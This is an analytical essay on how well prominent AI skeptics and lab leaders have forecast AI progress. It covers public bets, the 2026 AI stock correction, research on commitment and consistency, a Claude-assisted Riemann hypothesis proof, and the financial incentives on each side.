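Marcus's "approximately zero" makes sense only if solving a task requires a public, reliable demonstration. The bet is about whether each task is feasible, and by that standard two or three look done and several more are close.

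Marcus is still likely to win his bet with Miles Brundage. The two describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as at the limits of what the most capable people can do. Even if AI manages the first six, Brundage needs two of the last four. If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, Brundage needs everything else on the list, including the bug-free code. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance, so his position was hardly contrarian, and winning would be only weak evidence of his skill.

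Marcus would probably do worse under the terms he offered Musk in 2022, after Musk said that AGI was likely by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you \$500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) listed five tasks, and AI would have to do three for Musk to win. Four of them (films, novels, code and proofs) later reappeared in similar form in the Brundage bet, and the fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus put up \$100,000, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other supporters raised the pool to \$500,000, but Musk never took the bet. If AI can already handle novels and proofs, Marcus would lose if it also managed films in the three years left.

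### Has the AI bubble burst?

*Nasdaq set to confirm correction as AI spending worries mount* (Hathi and Cherian, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq share index fell to more than 10% below its record on November 5, 2026. The same day, Marcus (2026) wrote in his newsletter that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". He was more confident on November 16, when he wrote in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble" and that Anthropic would not find it easy to sell its shares to the public three days later.

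The sale was the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4. Marcus's prediction about the sale, his most specific, was wrong, although he had allowed that buyers might turn up anyway.

Optimists have done less well in the rest of the market. AI shares were recovering on December 1, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), and the Nasdaq closed at 24,800. Three days later it closed at 24,187, after news that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about \$50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target. Oracle shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Marcus had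 made an excellent call about this one company in September 2025, when he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". Anyone who bought \$100 of Oracle shares then had about \$39 left by the middle of November.

A 10% fall is weak evidence that a bubble has burst. MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) reports three such falls by November 2 in the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest nonfinancial companies. The index reached a new peak before the third fall, so anyone who said the bubble had burst after either of the first two would have been wrong.

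The economist Dean Baker agrees with Marcus. His *The AI Bubble* (2026) describes a bubble that is deflating fast, though he thinks the shares could partly recover. He isn't a neutral judge, because he had long argued that the sooner the bubble burst the better. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*, thinks customers are probably moving between companies, because Anthropic's revenue is still growing. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on the day OpenAI's figures hurt other companies' shares.

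Whether the bubble has burst also depends on how a burst is measured. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* uses revenue, which is harder to dispute than investors' mood. Remmelt wins if, among other conditions, Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below \$400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue falls below \$8.5 billion in any quarter through 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a one in four chance. By April, Anthropic was reportedly taking in more than \$2 billion a month, enough to pass the yearly threshold in under a week. OpenAI's revenue also roughly doubled between March and November. Judged by revenue, nothing has burst yet, though something has if the measure is what investors will pay for Oracle. Marcus's announcement was premature at best, but another few months of flat revenue at OpenAI could make it look prescient.

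### LeCun's table and Brooks's scorecard

LeCun made an unusually clear forecast about the limits of language models on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. Evidently, either text covers this more than he thought, or a model can work it out from other things people write.

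In 2023 Yann LeCun posed a puzzle about seven gears arranged in a ring, each meshed with its two neighbors. If someone turns the third gear clockwise, which way does the seventh turn? None of the gears can move, because neighboring gears must turn in opposite directions and an odd number of gears in a ring can't alternate all the way around. GPT-4 tended to get this wrong, then got it right when a user added that the question came from LeCun, who doubted that AI could answer it. Current models routinely solve puzzles like this.

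A defender could say that developers train models on any example that becomes famous, and that the examples were only meant to illustrate a gap in understanding. This defense may hold for the gears example, but it is weak for the table example, because LeCun had said that no amount of text would be enough. His broader forecasts are still open. Nobody can score his prediction about a new architecture displacing the current one before 2028 at the earliest.

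Brooks has the most careful system of the four. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most, he gives a year before which something will not happen, a year by which it will, or both. As the years pass, he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

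He predicted that a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns would not reach the public before 2025, which was about right. He also expected a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that large language models were it, which was a generous reading of his own forecast because they are a form of deep learning.

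Brooks's clearest miss is his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has some room to object, because passengers sometimes have to walk a little way to the car and remote staff can advise the car, but on an ordinary reading he was about eight years too pessimistic.

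Brooks's forecasts about robot hands appear to have held up well so far. In September, Marcus quoted him as saying that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. In his January 2026 update, Brooks predicted that robots in practical use would still be far less dexterous than people after 2036. His company stands to gain if he is right.

### Which way do the errors lean?

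If incentives push skeptics toward pessimism, their wrong forecasts should mostly be too pessimistic, and this tendency should be stronger in people with more at stake. The record fits the first prediction, since all six of Zitron's misses, both of LeCun's, and nearly all of Marcus's were too pessimistic.

AI progressed faster than almost everybody expected, including the experts and superforecasters surveyed in 2022. If 80% of everyone's errors in these years were too pessimistic, whatever their interests, a forecaster would make six pessimistic errors in a row about 26% of the time, compared with once in 64 tries if errors were equally likely to fall on either side. Zitron's six forecasts also weren't independent, because nearly all of them follow from his view that AI isn't very useful. If that view was wrong, most of them were going to fail together.

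When Brooks predicts that something won't happen before a certain year, he can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. If a forecaster made only predictions of this kind, every miss would be too pessimistic, even if they missed just one in fifty.

Attachment to a single big idea biases forecasts in the same way, even without a financial incentive. *2025 in AI predictions* grades forecasts, including some very bullish ones from social media. One pseudonymous account predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was about 37%. (Anthropic reported 74%, with tools, in November 2026.) Another writer expected a small model to match GPT-4, with effectively unlimited memory, within six months. Neither is known to have had much to gain. They seem to have believed in rapid progress and overestimated it, much as Zitron underestimated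 it.

The evidence fits the second part of the test poorly. By value, LeCun probably has the largest financial interest of the four, but his failed examples date from before he had a company to promote. Brooks co-founded a robotics company and has one of the better records. Zitron has the worst record and depends most on an audience, but his newsletter income is tiny compared with a stake in a company worth billions. Anyone could make the stakes match the records by choosing which kind of stake to count. Even with an agreed measure, a sample of four people chosen as famous skeptics could not show whether money, stubbornness or bad luck explains the failed forecasts.

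A better test would compare one person's errors on subjects where he has a stake with his errors on subjects where he has none. Brooks's scorecard allows a small version of this test, because he has no evident stake in rockets. He predicted that two companies would have launched people into orbit on US rockets by 2022. SpaceX did it in 2020, but Boeing didn't until June 2024, so he was too optimistic. One forecast about rockets and one about a taxi service are too few to prove anything, but somebody could make the same comparison using his whole list.

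Luu reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee examined a spreadsheet in which Zitron estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at \$3.6 billion, a figure that seemed to contradict the company's own. The spreadsheet left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, treated two months in the autumn as one, and skipped the end of October. Three of these errors lowered the total and one raised it. If careless errors are equally likely to raise or lower a total, at least three out of four would lower it about 31% of the time, so this pattern is not evidence of slanting. The errors do suggest that nobody checked a result that suited the argument, which happens to honest writers too.

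### What bets and scorecards reveal

A forecaster who cared only about his audience would avoid dates and clear tests, because he gets attention as soon as he makes a forecast, and a deadline only makes it easier to prove him wrong. A bet also gives him an opponent with a reason to publicize his mistakes. Marcus's bets and Brooks's annual reviews are therefore some evidence that they don't slant their forecasts to suit an audience.

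Offers to bet are much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning than against insincerity, because someone with a motivated but sincere belief will still bet on it. They can also bring publicity. Wadhwa and Marcus report that Marcus's newsletter had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours of the 2022 offer to Musk. Musk didn't answer, and Marcus could reasonably have guessed that he wouldn't, so the offer may have carried little risk.

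Brundage did accept, but even in that bet the money hardly matters. Both men pledged to donate their share whoever wins, so they are competing over who chooses the charities. Marcus is risking his reputation. He could have protected it better by making the tasks vaguer, though some are already vague, such as the one requiring a "Pulitzer-caliber" book. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which also comes from people who doubted that AGI was near, sets much tighter terms. For example, a robot must unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, in less than 120% of the time an average person takes.

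Brooks probably risks more with his scorecard than with any of these bets, because he cannot choose which old predictions to mention and has promised to keep publishing the results until he is 95.

Zitron also deserves some credit for naming a specific quarter for the crash. According to Luu, he later wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his prediction, and he has made fewer dated forecasts since. He may be protecting his reputation, or he may have learned how hard it is to time a crash.

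## Does a public prediction make a skeptic slower to revise?

Many people know Gary Marcus mainly for saying that deep learning was hitting a wall. A well-known forecast is professionally useful because editors know whom to call and readers know what to expect. If Marcus withdrew his, he would lose some of that benefit and have to admit the error publicly. A researcher who held the same opinion privately could change their mind without anyone noticing.

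Somebody famous for predicting superintelligence faces the same pressure, which would exist even if no money were involved. Researchers have tried to measure this pressure using students, imaginary companies and stock analysts.

### Why consistency looks like skill

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, asked 64 students to look at a text for a minute and estimate how often the letter "e" appeared. The students then did the same with a second text, which they knew contained the same number of e's. Another 32 students each chose one of two estimators for a third text, and earned more if that person did well. They knew only how far apart each estimator's first two answers were.

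Three quarters of those choosing between estimators picked the more consistent one. Estimators whose answers differed by five or less were chosen about 70% of the time, compared with about 22% for those whose answers differed by more than 30.

The estimators seem to have expected this. They knew from the start that somebody would judge them, and their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a separate group of 72 students whom nobody was going to judge. In that separate group, the more consistent students were also more accurate, so consistency was a sign of skill. Among the students who expected to be judged, consistency had no detectable connection with accuracy.

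The published version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), also concludes that people value consistency and that this leads others to act consistently. The finding that consistency loses its connection with accuracy is more useful for judging AI commentators. Commentators know that people check their old statements, so a long record of saying the same thing is weak evidence that they are good forecasters.

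Falk and Zimmermann's model shows when a person will stick to an answer she now doubts. Let a correct answer be worth 1 to her, and let $\beta$ be what she loses if everyone concludes that she is a poor judge. A share $\alpha$ of people are good judges who always know the answer, and so never change it. If $\ell$ is the chance that her first answer was right, given everything she has learned since, she does better by repeating it when

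$$\alpha\beta \geq 1 - 2\ell.$$

Suppose half of all people are good judges. A skeptic who thinks there is still a 45% chance that her first answer was right will stick to it if her reputation matters to her at least a fifth as much as being correct. If the chance has fallen to 5%, she will stick to it only if her reputation matters at least 1.8 times as much. Commitment should therefore delay a change of mind mostly while the evidence is mixed, and stop doing so when the evidence becomes overwhelming.

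Falk and Zimmermann add that sticking to an old answer stops looking impressive once everybody knows the situation has changed. This could help a skeptic who wants to revise, because new AI models come out every few months. She can say that the new model differs from the ones she criticized without saying she was wrong about the old ones.

In another of their experiments, 54 students guessed how many peas were in a bowl and earned more for better guesses. The bowl held 3,000. First, 28 of the students wrote down a guess, which the experimenter recorded, while the other 26 only looked at the bowl. All 54 then received a useful hint, an earlier group's average guess of 2,615, before making their final guess.

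About 54% of the students who had not committed themselves gave a final answer within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 28% of those who had. The committed students' final answers were about 512 peas further from the truth on average, although moving toward the hint would have improved 23 of their 28 first guesses. The sample is small, and people may hold on to a number they have just worked out whether or not anybody else has seen it. But these students had very little reputation at stake, since only an experimenter saw their first guesses.

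### Sticking with a failing decision

The classic evidence that people stick with a decision after it fails is a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. He asked 240 students to imagine running a company's finances. Some chose which of two divisions should get \$10 million, while others learned that a colleague had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another \$20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had failed gave the division they had chosen about \$13 million of the new money, compared with about \$9 million in the other groups.

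Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers reported in *Economics and Business Review* (2021) that their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, whether or not they had made the first decision themselves. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications also lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results.

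Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, found partial support with 400 participants. After a failure, people gave \$8.4 million to a division they had chosen and \$7.0 million to one a colleague had chosen. After a success, they gave \$11.5 million and \$9.0 million. People favored their own choices in both cases, but gave less after a failure. They seem to have been biased toward their earlier decisions, but failure doesn't seem to have strengthened that bias.

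Audiences may still reward people who refuse to back down. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) described a chief executive who had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants thought he had more integrity if he finished the product than if he abandoned it, but they did not rate him as clearly more able. In a second experiment, people entrusted 29% more money to somebody who had made the same stubborn choice. Skeptics who refuse to back down might therefore gain a reputation for honesty more than for competence. In the same paper, though, participants who made the decision themselves were no more stubborn when they knew somebody was watching.

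### Stock analysts with extreme forecasts

Students dividing imaginary money are very different from professional forecasters. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* (Beshears and Milkman, 2011) uses 130,499 pairs of profit forecasts by 6,202 analysts between 1990 and 2008. Each pair contains one analyst's forecasts from before and after a company announced its quarterly results.

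Suppose most analysts expect a profit of \$1.00 a share, one analyst expects \$1.10, and the company reports \$0.90. The results suggest that her colleagues were too optimistic and she was even more so. Beshears and Milkman studied how much an analyst in her position changes her forecast for the whole year.

Analysts who had agreed with the consensus changed their yearly forecasts by 5.7 cents for every extra 10 cents of earnings surprise. Analysts who had been one standard deviation away from it, in the wrong direction, changed theirs by 3.8 cents, about a third less. Beshears and Milkman compared each analyst's revisions with her own revisions for the same company at other times, so the difference isn't just due to stubborn people making extreme forecasts.

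Beshears and Milkman calculated what the outliers' forecasts would have been without the extra stubbornness. These adjusted forecasts were more accurate, which suggests that the outliers didn't have good private reasons to stand firm. The analysts' clients didn't reward stubbornness either. In an annual client survey that predicts analysts' pay, an analyst with no previous award had about a 4% chance of recognition, and being noticeably more stubborn than average reduced that chance by 0.3 percentage points.

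This is the best evidence that a public forecast slows revision, because it comes from professionals with a lot at stake. It suggests motivated reasoning or ordinary overconfidence more than slanting, since the analysts gained nothing obvious by sticking to their forecasts. The effect was proportionally about as large for forecasts that were too low as for those that were too high, so it gives no reason to expect AI skeptics to be slower to revise than enthusiasts.

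A reduction of a third still leaves a good deal of revision. If new evidence would lead an uncommitted forecaster to move her date for human-level AI nine years earlier, a similar effect would lead a committed one to move hers six years earlier. The effect could be larger among AI commentators, who don't learn every three months whether they were right, as analysts do.

### Tetlock's seven defences

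Tetlock went back to the political experts in his study after their forecasts had come due, and asked those who had been wrong what they made of it. *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences, which are easy to translate into arguments about AI:

- **The conditions were not met.** "I said language models would fail on their own, and this one had tools."
- **Something from outside interfered.** "The crash would have come if the government hadn't stepped in."
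- **It almost happened.** "Two more bad weeks and the company would have run out of money."
- **Only the timing was off.** "The bubble will burst, just not this year."
- **Nobody can predict this subject.** "Technology is too chaotic for one miss to mean anything."
- **It was the right mistake to make.** "Better to warn about a bubble too early than too late."
- **Unlikely things sometimes happen.** "I gave it a 10% chance, and 10% isn't zero."

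Any of these defences can be true. Events that are correctly given a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. But Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong used the defences much more than experts who had been right, who seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong. Hedgehogs used them more than foxes did, and changed their beliefs less.

A defence such as "I meant without tools" is fair if the forecaster wrote "without tools" in the original forecast, but unconvincing if they thought of it afterward.

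### Marcus and the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the number of primes up to any number $n$ stays within about $\sqrt{n}$ of a simple formula. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. The people who maintain Lean and its library have since verified the proof.

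Two days later, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, but argued that people were misreading it. He doubted that AI could have done it alone, because a brilliant mathematician had guided the work. The work had also relied on Lean, which he described as a symbolic AI system, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that took many people years to build. He wrote that medicine and business have nothing like this, so the method may not spread. He said this was "exactly as I predicted in 2024", when he had forecast that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was also amazing and changed little outside chess.

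None of Marcus's well-known predictions said that AI would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, so strictly speaking he had no failed forecast to defend. Hardly anyone else expected such a proof either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that in July the forecasting site Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s. A week before the announcement, its forecast was still 2035.

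But the proof is relevant to his general view, and his response resembles the first defence on Tetlock's list. His doubts apply to language models working alone, but this model worked with a human partner and a symbolic program.

One reading is that the standard for proving Marcus wrong has changed. "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" argued in March 2022 that deep learning is at its best when rough answers will do and mistakes don't matter much. A mathematical proof is the opposite, since one mistake can ruin it. Few readers of the essay in 2022 would have guessed that a language model would help settle the most famous problem in mathematics within five years. If Marcus credits symbols with the success, as he did with Claude Code, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against his theory.

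The other reading is that Marcus's theory always allowed for this. In the same 2022 essay, he wrote that no single approach would be enough and that researchers should combine deep learning with symbols. In July 2024, he praised Google DeepMind's systems for olympiad mathematics, one of which used Lean, as examples of the hybrid AI he had in mind. Citing the human partner is also consistent with his 2024 bet with Brundage, in which one task was for AI to make Nobel-caliber discoveries almost unaided.

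The dates mostly support the second reading. Marcus had stated both conditions, symbols and human help, well before the proof. His 2024 prediction was also correct, though many people at the AI labs expected the same thing, because a computer can automatically check a model's mathematics but not most of its other work.

Marcus's account of who did what is less convincing. Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, confirms that Alpöge chose the ideas to combine and led Claude to the right setting. But Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and credited it with a suggestion that he thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Marcus had written that, so far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts, although his post links to the announcement, in which Alpöge called one of the ideas "new and shocking".

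Marcus probably also gives Lean too much credit. Lean can check whether a step is valid and fill in some routine steps, but it doesn't come up with the idea for a proof. Alpöge says that he and Claude "also formalized" their argument, which sounds as though they already had much of it, though he doesn't say how much Lean's feedback helped them find it. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Those problems are far easier than the Riemann hypothesis, but the results show that a language model can produce correct proofs without a symbolic checker.

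The post ends by claiming that AI is still too unreliable for many uses and not profitable enough to justify the investment. These claims are old, since Marcus was making commercial forecasts in 2023, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't refute them, though a critic could say that raising them here changes the subject.

Marcus's post also commits him to a claim that could turn out to be wrong. If an AI system proves a comparable theorem with no expert guiding it, or makes a comparable advance in biology, where no program can check the answer, he can't explain it in the same way.

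### Three people who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), has responded to surprises in both ways. In that book he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. When Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He kept his view of intelligence but stopped treating chess as a test of it.

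In 2022, Hofstadter still thought little of language models. He and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that such answers were "cluelessly clueless". About a year later, he told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim that he expected AI to eclipse humans soon and that his core beliefs were collapsing, which he called "a very traumatic experience".

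Changing his mind seems to have harmed Hofstadter mainly by distressing him. He was in his late seventies, with a secure reputation that had never depended on a forecast about language models, and he had no subscribers to lose. He also gained attention, including a column by David Brooks in the *New York Times*. He was already afraid in 2014, when, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he told Google engineers that their work terrified him. He later changed his mind about how soon his fears might come true.

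Chollet had more at stake, since he was about to announce a company with a rival approach. After OpenAI's o3 did well on his ARC puzzles in December 2024, he wrote that people would need to update all their intuitions about what AI could do. He also said o3 wasn't AGI, and guessed it would score under 30% on the next version of the test. When that version came out, o3 scored about 3%, although later models did far better. In 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to five.

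The revision doesn't appear to have hurt Chollet, who could count o3 as support for his ideas. He gave up a claim about what OpenAI's models could do and kept his theory of intelligence. That was easier than admitting the theory was wrong, but it still changed his forecast by years.

Dwarkesh Patel, on whose podcast Chollet had criticized OpenAI, has doubted that AGI would come soon but has never been a career skeptic. In June 2025 he argued that AGI wasn't close because models can't learn on the job as an employee does, and he guessed that they would be able to around 2032. In early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

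Patel published this a week before the Riemann proof, but the speed of AI's progress in mathematics was already a major reason for his change of mind. He and Marcus had much the same evidence. Patel expects similar progress next in AI development, while Marcus expects it to stay mostly in mathematics. AI research may be a difficult case for Marcus's view, because researchers can automatically measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores, though not whether the whole research program is a good one.

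Patel probably had little to lose by revising. His podcast's selling point is conversations with people who disagree, many of his listeners work in AI, and a forecaster who moves a date can keep the rest of his reasoning. He might have gained credibility with listeners who admire people for changing their minds in public.

All three revised when they had strong new evidence, as Falk and Zimmermann's model would predict, and none of them earned a living mainly from the opinion he gave up. But they are on this list because they revised, so they can't show how often skeptics do. Looking only at today's prominent skeptics creates the opposite problem. Suppose twenty people publicly doubted AI in 2022, and each had a one in five chance of dropping the doubt in any given year. After four years, about eight would still be skeptics. They would look stubborn, even though they had been just as likely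 to change their minds as the twelve who did.

A better test of how strongly a public prediction binds a skeptic would be someone who makes a living from a forecast and gives it up. Zitron took a small step in that direction in mid-2026, when he admitted that the models had improved to a limited extent, but he did not change his forecast that the industry will collapse.

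## Are the incentives of skeptics and lab leaders symmetric?

Zitron earns his living from a forecast he still holds, as does the head of nearly every AI lab. When critics bring up a skeptic's interests, defenders often reply that the labs have interests too, as if that cancelled out the skeptic's.

"Symmetric" could mean that both sides have equal amounts at stake, or that their incentives push in opposite directions, so the truth probably lies somewhere between their forecasts. It could also mean that incentives change both sides' forecasts by the same amount, or that a reader can catch a slanted forecast equally easily on either side. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a rich founder with a billion dollars at stake might shift a forecast by only a month, while a writer with a few hundred subscribers at stake might shift one by ten years.

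### How much money is at stake

Anthropic was worth about \$1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, in The Straits Times, 2026). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives \$1.27 trillion at the same closing price, probably because that figure leaves out stock options and other shares the company hasn't issued yet.

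The stakes of Anthropic's founders are easier to work out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's \$81 billion IPO*, reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, worth about \$20 billion the day after the debut. By December 4, each stake was worth roughly \$29 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who honors the pledge would keep about \$5.8 billion, and a 1% rise in the share price would add \$58 million to that.

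The skeptics have far less money at stake. All of AMI Labs was worth \$4.53 billion when it raised money in March, less than a sixth of the value of one Anthropic founder's shares. Zitron's premium newsletter probably brings in between \$150,000 and \$560,000 a year.

Sam Altman is a partial exception among lab leaders. He told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. He still has his position and reputation at stake, as well as investments in energy companies that hope to supply data centers.

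The financial interest extends well beyond the founders. Cameron reports that Anthropic's staff held options and other equity worth over \$270 billion at the first day's closing price, and cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of them had more than \$10 million each. An Anthropic engineer who posts a forecast on social media may therefore stand to gain more from AI's success than any newsletter writer would from its failure.

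However, a writer's whole livelihood may rest on one view, while a founder is already rich. Each Anthropic founder sold about \$280 million of shares in the offering, so all seven would still be wealthy if the company collapsed tomorrow. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of your money hurts equally at any level of wealth, so that the pain of a loss is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{money before}}{\text{money after}}\right).$$

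In the earlier example, a skeptical newsletter writer changes his mind, a tenth of his paying subscribers cancel, and his profit falls by 16%. On this assumption, that hurts him about as much as a 16% fall in Anthropic's shares would hurt a founder who owned nothing else. Losing 90% of his income would hurt the writer about three times as much as losing half their wealth would hurt the founder.

The calculation leaves out a founder's responsibility for the company. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a \$1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and has committed \$900 billion to computing power and related infrastructure. If investors came to expect slow progress, the company might not be able to raise the money it needs. LeCun has a similar responsibility to his employees and investors, on a much smaller scale.

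Lab leaders have far more money at stake than skeptics do. The pressure each person feels could be much more equal, and a writer with one source of income could feel even more of it than a lab leader.

### Do the incentives point in opposite directions?

Lab leaders gain when people expect rapid progress, because investors pay more for shares, engineers want to join and customers sign longer contracts. They also have some reason not to overpromise, since a disappointing product can hurt a company that has talked it up. But that risk matters less for a forecast about 2030 than for one about next month's model.

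Lab leaders don't always sound optimistic about AI investment. In a *Time* interview that Marcus reproduces in part, Altman said he was worried about the world's plans for building computing capacity, but not about OpenAI's. This is a warning about a bubble, but OpenAI would benefit if its rivals built less.

The skeptics' interests are more varied than the lab leaders', since LeCun and Chollet need investors to keep believing in AI, and Zitron has clients in the industry he attacks. LeCun and Chollet are closer to Altman than to Zitron on whether AI will reach human level within a decade or so.

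The incentives are therefore roughly opposite on one question, whether current methods will keep improving quickly. Even on that question, a reader can't find the truth by averaging the two sides, because one may be further off than the other. The heads of the labs also share nearly the same interest, so when three of them agree that powerful AI is close, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had different things to gain.

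### Does talk of danger sell AI?

Several lab leaders also say that AI could be catastrophic. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Critics have long suspected that such warnings are a form of advertising.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI's risks help to sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilization. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He accepts that the risks may be real.

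Andreessen accused some chief executives who warn about AI of wanting protective regulation, but he also allowed that others who warn about it may be sincere. Fisher and Severini note that he called this second group "naive ideologues".

LeCun disagrees that the warnings help. He told Forlini that Altman and Amodei's talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because it terrifies the public and damages the industry. He also called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. In October 2023, LeCun had accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of trying to capture AI regulation, which is closer to Andreessen's charge. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, although someone who is deluded about the danger could also lobby for rules that suit him.

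The warnings can also harm the companies that make them. Anthropic told investors that influential politicians had criticized its public positions and its executives' statements, and that it could face "political backlash", with possible consequences including investigations and worse treatment in government contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nolan reports a further warning that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. That dispute began when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so not all of the potential harm comes from talk of extinction.

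The filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in a 335-page document, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. But a company that warns of a harm is harder to sue if the harm occurs, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

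Ortutay reports that Anthropic had planned to charge between \$70 and \$78 a share in its debut and ended up charging \$83. This was about two months after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company with a widely read warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The high price shows that such warnings did not scare buyers away, but nobody knows what buyers would have paid without them.

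On balance, marketing is a poor explanation for why the warnings exist. Yudkowsky was writing about dangerous superintelligence years before any of today's labs existed. Meta mostly did without such warnings while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, though it could easily have copied its rivals if warnings reliably sold products. Amodei published his most hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, about a month before Amazon put another \$4 billion into Anthropic. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so companies apparently prefer to sell convenience when they pay for advertising. Still, the warnings may well help with recruiting, since some researchers want to work somewhere that takes the danger seriously.

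This dispute hardly matters for forecasts of progress. A lab leader who warns that AI might kill everyone by 2030 is assuming that AI will be extremely capable by then. The warning may go against his interest in looking harmless, but not against his interest in having people expect rapid progress. Readers should therefore be careful about treating a lab leader's alarm as an admission like LeCun's praise for language models at mathematics.

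People outside the labs who warn of catastrophe face the same charge as skeptics. Their organizations depend on donors who share their fears, and some of them sell books. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", referring to the effective altruism movement. Anthropic's success could also benefit them directly. The founders' pledges were worth about \$160 billion at the price on December 4, so groups working on AI risk would receive \$1.6 billion if 1% went to them. These incentives are a reason to check their arguments, as they are with skeptics.

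### What lab leaders can see

Lab leaders see models months before the public does. They also see how each model improved during training, which experiments failed and how much customers are spending. Skeptics have no comparable private information. Marcus can test a model only after its release, and Zitron has to piece together revenue figures from leaks and news reports.

A week before Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in 2035. Anybody who had seen a nearly finished draft could have given a far better forecast that week, regardless of how many shares they owned.

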